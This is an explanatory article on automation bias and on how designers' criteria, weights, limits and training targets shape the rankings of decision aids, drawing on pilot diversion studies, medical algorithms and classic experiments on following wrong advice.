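# Automation bias and designers' criteria in decision aids for high-stakes operations

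## What automation bias is and where a decision aid's criteria come from

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A decision aid is software that advises the person making a decision. Pilots use decision aids to compare airports, air-defence crews to identify aircraft on radar, physicians to check a diagnosis or a prescription, and air traffic controllers to find aircraft on converging paths. Early discussion of automation bias dealt mostly with aircraft cockpits, and researchers later studied it in medicine, process control and military command.

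The designers of an aid that ranks options choose the ranking criteria. They decide which factors to include, how much each factor counts and what level of each is too poor to accept. An operator who picks the top-ranked option also adopts these decisions, often without having seen them.

A diversion, in which a flight lands at an airport other than its planned destination, illustrates how many such decisions go into one ranking. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a diversion aid and gave it to 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In one scenario, a flight from Tenerife to Munich is over open sea, about halfway to the European mainland, when a passenger vomits and complains of extreme chest pain. A doctor in the next seat suspects a heart attack. The pilot selects the type of emergency on a tablet, and the aid shows a table of the surrounding airports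 with runway, weather and operational information, the time to each airport and the fuel that would remain on arrival. One version of the aid sorts this table by its own evaluation, here with Casablanca at the top, and marks up to three airports as recommended.

The table of airports that a pilot first sees depends on choices the researchers made earlier. They picked the criteria for judging the options, such as time to landing or crosswind, and gave each one a weight, which sets how much it counts against the others. They also set limits, the values at which an option starts to count as failing a criterion. The aid colours a value yellow where an airport barely meets a criterion and red where it fails. A sensible limit depends on the situation. A crosswind of 16 knots may be no great concern on an ordinary day but critical with a failed engine, so the researchers prepared different settings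 for different emergencies. These settings apply by default, but a pilot can relax or remove a criterion, or sort the table by another column.

A scoring function then combines each option's values on all the criteria into one number, which is used to rank the options. The researchers tuned their function by hand, without machine learning, but they acknowledge that the large number of criteria still makes it hard to work out why a given airport is or isn't recommended.

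Before the main study, the researchers put the heart-attack case to four other pilots, who said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, whichever was faster. They wanted to stay within Europe, where they expected the passenger to get better treatment and the flight to be easier to continue. The researchers deliberately kept Casablanca as the recommendation to see how pilots would react to an option they were not comfortable with.

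In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Automation bias doesn't explain this, because a quarter of the pilots used a version with neither recommendations nor coloured highlights, and all but one of them also chose Casablanca. Fourteen pilots across the study said they would generally prefer Faro, for much the same reasons as the first four, but they decided on Casablanca because the emergency was urgent and it was about ten minutes closer. Some who had flown in the region added that reluctance to divert to Africa is common among their colleagues but unwarranted in this case.

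So the scenario contains a real disagreement about priorities, and there is no sign that the aid settled it. Zhang and colleagues hold that most diversion decisions have no inherent right or wrong. But a ranked table still depends on how many minutes a better hospital is worth, and somebody has to set that value before the passenger falls ill.

### Omission, commission and complacency

Researchers divide the errors that come from automation bias into two types. An omission error is a failure to act because the decision aid gave no prompt. For example, if an aircraft is leaking fuel and no alert appears, a crew that has come to wait for alerts may fly on even though the fuel gauge is falling faster than the flight plan allows. A commission error is following a decision aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it, such as heading for the recommended airport while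 a notice on the same screen lists its runway as closed.

Complacency is insufficient monitoring of automation. It typically develops when a system has worked well for a long time and the operator has other tasks to attend to. For years researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in 2010 and concluded that the two overlap heavily and that attention is central to each. They differ partly in what experimenters measure. Researchers studying complacency measure whether the operator looked at the raw information, while those studying automation bias measure what the operator then decided, so the crew with the leaking tank could be an example in either kind of study.

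The same review gives three reasons why people lean on aids. They prefer to decide in the way that takes the least mental effort, they believe the aid's analysis is better than their own, and they work less hard at a task they share with a colleague or a machine. These reasons apply whether the advice is good or bad, so a person may follow both kinds in the same frame of mind, and the habit becomes noticeable only when the advice is bad. The separate term overreliance therefore refers to following a decision aid when doing so makes the decision worse.

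A decision aid can also influence operators who check its output rather than trusting it blindly. System-induced bias is a shift in operators' choices caused by how an aid selects, ranks or highlights options. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots were short of time and tended to consider only the first airport in the table. In the versions without recommendations, this was the nearest airport, because the researchers had sorted the table by time to destination by default. Pilots in a hurry may well have wanted the nearest airport anyway, so the study does not establish that the sort order changed anyone's mind. But it does show that a default could influence pilots before they begin comparing options.

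### Wrong facts and unsuitable criteria

Discussions of automation bias often fail to distinguish two kinds of bad advice. In the first, the aid gets a fact wrong. For example, a cockpit aid reports a fire in the left engine when the right engine is burning, or a medical aid lists a drug interaction that does not exist. In the second, the facts are right but the aid ranks options by unsuitable criteria, which leave out something that matters or reflect priorities the operator would not share.

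When a decision aid reports a wrong fact, other evidence contradicts it. If the aid falsely reports an engine fire, the pilot can check the engine's own temperature gauge and fire detector, and can see that the engine is running normally. A pilot who cross-checks will find the contradiction, and the definition of a commission error assumes that there is one to find. The remedy of checking the other instruments is easy to state, even if people under pressure fail to apply it.

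A pilot cannot detect unsuitable criteria by checking the table against the instruments. Casablanca really is the nearest airport, and the figures in its row may all be accurate. The instrument readings will match the table, because the instruments measure time, wind and fuel, not how much time should count against the quality of medical care. Checking the facts can even make matters worse, because finding them correct makes the pilot more confident in the ranking.

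A missing criterion is somewhat easier to catch than a weight that the operator would reject. In another scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a power failure closes Hamburg airport. Their aid recommends Hanover, the usual alternate, and ignores traffic. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. Poor advice in situations that the designers did not anticipate or model is called brittleness, though here the researchers built it in deliberately. A pilot who thinks of the traffic at Hanover can ask air traffic control about it. There is no similar fact to check for an objectionable weight, so the pilot would have to notice that the order of the list implies a trade-off, work out what the trade-off is, and disagree with it.

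Highlighting makes a gap in the criteria even harder to see. Some pilots in the study who already had an airport in mind felt that a row with no coloured cells confirmed their choice. That conclusion is reasonable if the table covers everything relevant. However, a factor without a column cannot be highlighted, so an airport whose only drawback is that factor appears to have none.

A single coloured cell in a decision aid can combine a fact with a criterion without showing the reader which is which. In the Hamburg scenario, the aid marked some runways in red because their braking action was "medium to good", which means slightly wet. The reading was accurate, but the red colour reflected the researchers' view of when conditions become a problem, and pilots objected that such a runway was not critical.

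People who know the work can recognize unsuitable criteria. The four pilots in the preliminary discussion brought up traffic at Hanover without prompting, but they were talking the case through among colleagues, with no ranked list to start from and no aircraft to fly. They had their own view to compare with a recommendation, which an operator who begins with the list may never form.

Crews also get less feedback on a choice of airport than on an error such as shutting down the wrong engine, which they discover quickly. After landing at the top-ranked airport, a crew sees an ambulance take the passenger away but cannot know how the second-ranked airport would have turned out. If the weights are poor, the same choice can recur for years without causing anything that anyone would report as an incident.

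### The designer's part in earlier writing

Concern about designers' choices predates current decision aids. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over control and people supervised them. She observed that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system, yet designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures for this, explaining that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them because some kinds of error are more readily reported than others and an error's origin is often disputed.

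Bainbridge's argument about supervision applies more directly to ranked lists. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more dimensions and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". But the computer is there because somebody considered human judgement inadequate for the job, so it is unclear which should prevail when the two differ. Bainbridge called this an impossible task for the human monitor.

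To make this possible, she also proposed that when a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods, criteria and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace back through the steps to see how far they agree. Elsewhere in the paper she asked that automatic systems "fail obviously", but unsuitable criteria are a kind of failure that is very hard to notice.

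Much of this may not fully apply to decision aids, because it concerns computers that act, and a decision aid only advises. A pilot given a list of airports can still choose among them, while a plant supervisor may no longer have a choice. But Bainbridge also had doubts about advice, because operators who follow it respond more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking.

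In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, so it includes both complacency and automation bias. Disuse is neglect of automation, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever role the automation happens to create. Abuse can promote misuse, so on this account an operator's overreliance may partly result from designers' and managers' earlier decisions.

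An online summary of their article, *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, makes the stronger claim that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer. Its example is a weight-on-wheels sensor, which detects whether an aircraft is on the ground so that the system can block certain pilot actions in the air. If the sensor fails, the system blocks those actions when the pilot needs them. The summary extends the argument to managers, citing a transit railway whose policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a collision.

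A failed sensor, however, is a case of wrong facts, which the idea of relocated error describes well. It describes a disputed weight less well, because a weight that favours ten minutes of flying time over a preferred hospital need not be an error. In that case, a decision about priorities, on which competent people differ, has moved from pilots to designers.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had discussed such choices a year earlier in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Their first example is the ranking of flights in Sabre and Apollo, the American Airlines and United Airlines reservation systems that dominated the field in the 1980s. Both systems favored journeys on a single carrier. Airlines that depended on connections with other carriers therefore appeared lower in the list, and travel agents booked mostly from the first screen.

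Friedman and Nissenbaum use "bias" for a property of the system, whereas "automation bias" describes its user. They also reserve the word for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly against particular people or groups, which many questionable rankings of airports do not. Their account of where bias originates applies more easily to decision aids. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and practices older than the system. A designer who shared the reluctance to land in Africa and wrote a criterion to match would introduce it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, as when designers omit traffic because no data feed supplies it. Emergent bias appears only in use, after circumstances or users have changed. An airline that adopts an aid tuned for another carrier's routes could encounter it on the first day, even if the software works as its designers intended.

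## How weights, limits and missing criteria decide a ranking

For the aid that put Casablanca first, Zhang and colleagues used a weighted sum as the scoring function. The score of an airport *a* is

S(a) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion *i* and sᵢ(a) is a subscore, a number for how well the airport does on that criterion alone. The sum needs subscores because nobody can add minutes to knots without first converting both to a common scale.

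Each subscore in their aid is piecewise linear, so its graph is made of straight lines that meet at a bend. An airport gains points for doing better than the limit and loses them at a faster rate for falling short. This fits how most people think about safety margins, since being half an hour short of fuel does far more harm than an extra half hour does good.

In a weighted sum, an airport penalized for failing one criterion can make up for it with a high enough score on another. If designers want to exclude any airport that fails the first criterion, they have to add a separate rule.

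### Three airports, worked through

An earlier design shows how easily such a ranking can change. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) showed eight experienced pilots a clickable mock-up of a diversion aid, again for a passenger with a heart attack. The mock-up compares five airports on twelve criteria, but the example here uses only three airports and three criteria. The values and the first set of limits come from the mock-up, while the scoring was made up for this example. Airports are listed by four-letter code (EDDF is Frankfurt).

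| | Limit | EDDF | EDOG | EDTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until landing | 40 min | 25 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Crosswind | 15 kt | 3 kt | 20 kt | 2 kt |
| Distance to hospital | 3 km | 2.9 km | 3.5 km | 2.7 km |

Lower is better on all three criteria, so a simple subscore is (limit − value) / limit. If the result is negative, the airport has failed the criterion and the subscore is tripled as a penalty. For EDDF, the time subscore is (40 − 25) / 40 = 0.375, the crosswind subscore is (15 − 3) / 15 = 0.800, and the distance subscore is (3 − 2.9) / 3 = 0.033. The same formula gives EDTY subscores of 0.250, 0.867 and 0.100.

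EDOG is the quickest to reach and scores 0.500 for time, but it fails the other two criteria. It scores (15 − 20) / 15 = −0.333 for crosswind and (3 − 3.5) / 3 = −0.167 for distance, which become −1.000 and −0.500 after tripling.

The next table shows the totals under four settings. Weights are listed in the order time, crosswind, distance. The last row also raises the crosswind limit to 25 knots and the distance limit to 5 kilometres.

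| Setting | EDDF | EDOG | EDTY | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.375 + 0.800 + 0.033) / 3 = 0.403 | (0.500 − 1.000 − 0.500) / 3 = −0.333 | (0.250 + 0.867 + 0.100) / 3 = 0.406 | EDTY |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.188 + 0.200 + 0.008 = 0.396 | 0.250 − 0.250 − 0.125 = −0.125 | 0.125 + 0.217 + 0.025 = 0.367 | EDDF |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.300 + 0.080 + 0.003 = 0.383 | 0.400 − 0.100 − 0.050 = 0.250 | 0.200 + 0.087 + 0.010 = 0.297 | EDDF |
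| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1, raised limits | 0.300 + 0.088 + 0.042 = 0.430 | 0.400 + 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.450 | 0.200 + 0.092 + 0.046 = 0.338 | EDOG |

Each of the three airports comes first under at least one setting, although no fact about any of them has changed.

Equal weights, which may seem neutral, produce the oddest result. EDTY ranks first because a crosswind one knot lighter than Frankfurt's and a hospital 200 metres closer together outweigh five more minutes in the air. A pilot with a heart-attack patient on board would be unlikely to make that trade. Frankfurt moves ahead if the time weight rises only from 0.333 to 0.35 and the other two criteria share the rest equally.

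The limits explain this oddity because they set the scale of each subscore. One minute changes the time subscore by 1/40, or 0.025, while one kilometre changes the distance subscore by 1/3, or 0.333. With equal weights, a kilometre on the ground counts as much as 13 minutes of flying, and beyond the 3-kilometre limit, where the penalty applies, as much as 40 minutes. An ambulance usually covers a kilometre in a minute or two. The third setting, with 0.8 on time, makes a kilometre count as much as about 1.7 minutes, which is much closer to what the patient would experience. A designer who chose three equal weights would probably not have noticed this without calculating how many minutes a kilometre was worth.

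Raising the two limits together moves EDOG from last place to first. EDOG no longer fails on crosswind or distance, so it avoids the tripled penalties, and the wider scale makes every knot and kilometre count for less. Neither change looks reckless by itself, since airliners do land in crosswinds of 25 knots and five kilometres is a short ambulance ride.

A crew that followed this ranking might be unable to land. In the mock-up, visibility at EDOG is 100 metres below the landing minimum, but the three-criterion sum left visibility out. Omitting a criterion has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of zero, but the screen shows no zero for a pilot to question. The same thing happened with traffic in the researchers' later study, where six of the eight pilots who used the recommendations-only version chose Hanover without considering how busy it would be.

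EDTY, which the mock-up lists last, also looks better in the short table than in the full one. It is the only one of the five airports without a rescue helicopter service, and its approach lacks the precision guidance specified in the mock-up.

Adding visibility to the sum as a fourth criterion might not solve the problem, because if its weight were small, the shorter flight could still outweigh the fog. A rule that removes airports below the landing minimum would keep EDOG off the list, but it could also remove an airport that a crew needs in an emergency. With a fire on board, they may prefer a landing in poor visibility to no landing at all. The designer therefore has to decide whether each criterion should exclude an airport or only lower its rank, as well as how much weight to give it.

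### Slopes, uncertainty and the length of the list

The penalty slope is easy to overlook because it has no obvious meaning outside the formula. Under the third setting, tripling shortfalls leaves EDOG last, with 0.250 against 0.297 for EDTY. If the designer doubles them instead, EDOG rises to second place with 0.300. This hardly matters to a pilot who reads the whole table, but a pilot who sees only the top two airports would see EDOG only if shortfalls were doubled.

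The number of options a designer chooses to display can also affect the outcome. Marking one airport instead of three gives the pilot less to read but also less to compare. The pilot can't tell from a rank whether the scores for first and second place differ by 0.003 or by 0.3.

A ranking also depends on how the designer handles uncertain values. Suppose a forecast gives a crosswind of either 10 or 20 knots, with equal chances. The designer could average the two winds first, which gives 15 knots, exactly at the original limit, and a subscore of zero. Or the designer could score each wind separately and average the results. Ten knots scores 0.333 and twenty knots scores −1.000 after tripling, so the average is −0.333. The second method gives the airport a lower score because it counts the chance of a crosswind above the limit. A cautious designer might score only the worse wind. The 2023 mock-up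 uses colour to show the pilot how likely an airport is to meet each criterion, but the colour does not show how the uncertainty affected the order.

Defaults determine how many of these settings the pilot considers. In the mock-up, pilots first rank the criteria by importance, starting from suggestions that depend on the type of emergency. This gives them real control, but some of the choice remains with the designer because the formula requires numerical weights, and different weights can fit the same order. If a pilot puts time first, crosswind second and distance third, weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 fit that order, and so do 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

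### When a model learns the weights

In the examples so far, a person wrote every number in the formula by hand. Some designers instead assign a numerical penalty to each unwanted outcome and let a computer derive the advice, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. In machine learning, the computer also works out the weight of each input, such as crosswind or blood pressure, from past cases. Designers still choose what the model should learn to predict (the target variable) and how training should count its errors (the loss function).

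*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses a simple hiring example to show how the choice of target can affect who is selected. A company wants software to pick out good employees from applications. The computer needs a measurable target, so the company might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do everything else better. The target can thus give weight to where applicants live, even though nobody entered a weight for it.

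Designers often settle for such substitutes because, as *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) explains, machine learning requires an explicit definition that refers to something measurable. The outcome people care about may have no good records. Police data, for instance, contain arrests rather than crimes, and arrests are a racially biased measure of crime. Designers then often choose between a more relevant outcome with poor labels and a less relevant one with accurate labels.

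The best-known medical case involves software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The designers trained it to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to get into the programme than equally ill white patients, and that a more direct measure of need made the selection fairer and more accurate. The software could predict costs well and still rank patients poorly, just as a list could give the correct number of minutes to Casablanca but leave out the quality of its hospitals.

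*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to these data and found that when only the substitute target is available, removing some inputs can improve both accuracy and fairness. This would be surprising in a hand-built ranking. The problem in the airport example was a missing criterion, but when a model has the wrong target, an extra input may do harm because it can improve the model's cost predictions without helping it find the patients in need.

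A target can also mislead when it looks right. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes a 1995 project in which Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues developed models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The target was death, which was recorded accurately. One program trained on these records associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients had done well because doctors treated them as urgent cases. An admissions aid that ranked patients by this prediction would have moved them down the list and taken away the care that had kept them alive. The doctors needed to know each patient's risk of death if every patient received the same care, and no hospital had records of that.

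Some of what matters to a decision may not appear in any target. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for factors that people care about but a predictive model reflects incompletely or not at all. This is the equivalent, in a learned model, of a missing criterion. Designers can combine several targets, but then they must again decide how much weight to give each one. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that they can use this freedom to reduce unequal treatment between groups. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), aids that aim at narrow outcomes can also change users' own criteria for deciding.

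The loss function affects the results less visibly. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) treats it as an incentive that a person sets for a machine, because training searches for the model with the smallest expected loss, and whoever defines the loss therefore defines what counts as a good model. Suppose designers consider a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm and multiply the loss for missed cases by nine. With the common logarithmic loss, the best possible output for a patient whose true risk is *q* is then 9q / (9q + 1 − q). For a true risk of 10 per cent, this is 0.9 / 1.8, or 50 per cent.

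Training a model to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm may be a sensible way to make it cautious. But a doctor who reads "50 per cent" on the screen will probably take it for a medical estimate, when it is a 10 per cent estimate raised by somebody's view of how bad it is to miss a case. A pilot can see a crosswind limit in a column header and change it, but the doctor's screen doesn't show the factor of nine, and changing it would normally mean retraining the model or correcting its output.

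### Why a threshold contains a value judgement

A cut-off can also express the same nine-to-one ratio. Suppose an aid gives a well-calibrated probability *p* that a patient is ill, and the designer must choose how high *p* must be before the aid raises a flag. Let M be the harm from a missed illness and F the harm from a false alarm. The average harm is *p*M without a flag and (1 − *p*)F with one, so a flag is worthwhile when *p* is greater than F / (F + M). The cut-off is 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. Medical data can improve the estimate of *p*, but they cannot determine how M compares with F, because that depends on how much people mind each kind of error.

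The philosopher of science Richard Rudner made this argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), long before there were decision aids of this kind. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want to be much surer about the drug because a mistake there would be morally worse, even though the evidence could be equally strong in both cases.

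A threshold can be hard to notice in medical imaging software. To estimate the volume of blood in a heart from a scan, a program can count light pixels as blood and dark ones as muscle. Because the scan is noisy and the border is blurred, a programmer has to choose how light a pixel must be to count as blood. A higher threshold gives a smaller volume, which may change a borderline patient's diagnosis. A doctor who is afraid of missing a disease and a researcher who wants to keep false findings out of a data set could reasonably prefer different thresholds. The programmer may have had neither in mind, and may have reused the component from another program.

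Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave it to others to act. He answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which still requires a judgement. This answer seems incomplete for decision aids, because some displays contain more judgement than others even if some judgement always remains. Showing "20 kt" relies on somebody's view that the wind reading is reliable enough to display, but it leaves the pilot to decide whether 20 knots is too much. Showing the same figure in red partly makes that decision for the pilot.

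Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who objected to Rudner's version of the argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, based on the form in which they have to communicate their results. Her version suits decision aids better, since an aid must also present its results in some form, and a rank or a colour leaves out much of the information behind it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the argument to the evaluation of machine-learning models, using a contest in predicting people's life outcomes, where wrongly concluding that prediction works could misdirect public money and wrongly concluding that it fails could make policy less effective.

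An aid's ranking can be defended as a conditional claim: if time counts for 80 per cent and the limits are 25 knots and 5 kilometres, then EDOG comes first. Designers with opposite priorities could agree on every step of that arithmetic because it involves no value judgements. This defence works well when the pilot has chosen the weights, but a pilot who has never looked at the default weights sees the ranking without the conditions it depends on.

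McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made a similar complaint about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). By McDougall's account, the ranking served one value, the longest possible life. Some patients want that above all, but others with a terminal illness would rather have less treatment and more comfort, and for them the top-ranked treatment could be the wrong one to consider first. McDougall also objected that nothing prompted doctors and patients to see that the ranking depended on values. Many people may not expect it to. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40 per cent of respondents thought that computer programs could make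 decisions without human bias.

The doctor and patient can still discuss the list and choose an option further down, but McDougall found this insufficient because the patient's values then come in as a reaction to a ranking based on someone else's values. She proposed "value-flexible" systems that would record the patient's preferences before ranking the options. When the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci criticized her article, she replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities in such systems as well as risks.

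Her argument alone cannot establish whether a list of this kind changes what patients choose, so that has to be tested. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring value-congruence, the match between what people say they care about and what they choose. The measure comes from research on leaflets and other aids for patients, but it would also work in a cockpit. Researchers could ask pilots for their priorities before the table appears and then check whether their choice of airport fits those priorities.

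### The case for fixed criteria

There are good reasons to let designers set the criteria and keep them fixed. Crews in the same situation would get the same ranking. Designers would also have time to debate the weights, while a pilot in an emergency may have only minutes to decide. One pilot whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed for the 2023 study said that decisions get worse as time gets shorter. Four pilots in the later experiment said that aids can suggest a good but unfamiliar airport and do not overlook things under time pressure.

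Many airlines in Europe already train pilots in FOR-DEC, a fixed sequence of facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. FOR-DEC prescribes only the steps of a decision and leaves the crew to judge how much each risk or benefit counts.

Fixed criteria could also keep a crew's or an airline's convenience from outweighing passengers' safety. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. A firm minimum for the fuel remaining at arrival would have counted against Vienna however convenient it was, provided the fuel estimate allowed for the extra drag from the landing gear.

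When users can adjust a decision aid's criteria, they can mistake their own preference for independent support. In the 2024 experiment, some pilots whose favourite airport was not among the recommendations removed or relaxed criteria to see whether it would appear. Those who succeeded took the new recommendation as confirmation, although their own changes had largely produced it. One pilot did not succeed, which was useful because it made him think further about his decision.

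The three-airport example partly supports the case for fixed criteria. A captain might want to land at EDOG, perhaps because the airline has staff there. If the captain can give time a weight of 0.8 and raise two limits, EDOG ranks first. With the original limits fixed and the other two criteria weighted equally, EDOG could rank first only if time had more than 90 per cent of the total weight, a setting few people could defend afterwards.

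But under the original limits, EDOG ranks low because of its crosswind and its hospital, and the fog doesn't affect its score. Fog often comes with light winds. If the crosswind at EDOG were 5 knots instead of 20, its score under the third setting would be 0.400 + 0.067 − 0.050 = 0.417, and it would rank above Frankfurt, at 0.383, even with the original limits. Every crew using the aid that day would see an airport below the landing minimum at the top of the list. This consistency would make the mistake more common, and a second crew that checked with the same aid wouldn't catch it.

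Consistency also gives no reason to prefer either of the first two settings. Equal weights would send every crew to EDTY, and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would send every crew to Frankfurt. The case for fixed criteria is therefore strongest for limits such as minimum fuel, where nearly everyone agrees on what is unacceptable and the temptation to bend the rule is greatest. It is weaker for deciding how much a minute should count against a kilometre or a better hospital, where experienced pilots may differ for good reasons. Even there, an airline could agree on weights with its pilots in advance and print them beside the list. This would keep most of the benefit of deciding early without leaving the choice to a software designer.

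## Experiments in which the aid's advice was wrong

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested how often people follow bad advice. They give participants an aid that is occasionally wrong while the other instruments are right. Most of the deliberate errors are wrong facts rather than unsuitable criteria, so participants who check can find them.

### Twelve crews and a damaged engine

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment published by Mosier, Palmer and Degani in 1992, which it calls seminal. It reports that 75 per cent of pilots complied when an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down an engine that was not on fire, whereas only 25 per cent made the same error with a traditional checklist.

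The percentages come from very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, put twelve crews from one airline into a NASA simulator to compare two electronic checklists with a paper one. The first electronic version required the crew to confirm each item by touching the screen, while the second marked completed items automatically. Four crews used each type. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, later analysed the video recordings and described the flight. Soon after take-off from San Francisco, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds. Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was much worse, with very little thrust and very low readings. The researchers therefore counted shutting down the left engine as an error.

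One of the four crews with the paper checklist shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight with an electronic checklist. The figures thus refer to crews rather than pilots, and the 75 per cent is probably three of the four crews with one of the electronic versions. If six of the twelve crews would have made this error with any checklist, chance alone would put no more than one of them in the paper group about 27 per cent of the time. Segal regretted that nobody had rigorously analysed the difference statistically.

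It is also unclear to what extent the crews were following bad advice, because Segal's description of the scenario includes the brief fire warning but no checklist instruction to shut down the left engine. All twelve crews landed safely. An experienced pilot who observed every flight rated the crews with the automatic checklist highest for communication and decision making (4.3 out of 5, compared with about 3.9 for crews with the paper checklist).

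Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) drew a more limited conclusion in *Electronic Checklists* than the percentages suggest. They argued that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to judge the aircraft's state from the checklist itself, and that the same can happen when crews perform the steps from memory. The crews that left both engines running had discussed more information about the aircraft, which fits this explanation. But the experiment is weak evidence that electronic checklists cause wrong shutdowns.

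### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

Later experiments were larger and used students instead of pilots. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with the help of a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions with people who did the task without it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

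Eighty students each had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. For half of them, an aid announced these events and told them what to press. Of the 100 events in the session, the aid failed to announce six, where students could make omission errors, and gave a wrong instruction at another six, where they could make commission errors. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

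The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly. The figures for the last two kinds of event follow from the reported error rates and totals.

| Type of event | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events at which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
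| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18. The difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

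The aided group did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the difference between the groups as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. Aided students got about eleven more events right than unaided students when the aid was right, and about six fewer when it was wrong or silent. If students had behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20 per cent of events. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in an aircraft, shutting down the wrong engine could be worse than missing any number of map points.

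The experiment is a good test of whether people rely on advice instead of the available evidence. Whether a gauge is in the red zone is a matter of fact, the students knew they could trust the gauges, and those without the aid had little trouble reading them. However, the experiment cannot test a conflict of priorities, because the researchers had fixed the right answer in advance.

The 65 per cent figure also cannot serve as an estimate for airliners. An aid that was wrong or silent 12 times in 100 would be unlikely to stay in a cockpit for long. A more reliable aid would create fewer occasions for error, but operators might check it less on each occasion because they had rarely seen it fail. An experiment with a single error rate cannot show which effect is larger.

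On average, the students thought the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so overestimating it does not explain their behaviour. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, and this feeling correlated more strongly with commission errors (0.66) than with omission errors (0.44). However, they reported the feeling after the task, so it may partly be an explanation they arrived at in hindsight.

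### Airline pilots and accountability

Pilots have much more practice than students in reading instruments, and more reason to care about the result. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show most information on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated flights with automation failures that could lead to omission and commission errors. The researchers held some pilots accountable for their performance but not others, expecting accountability to make them more careful.

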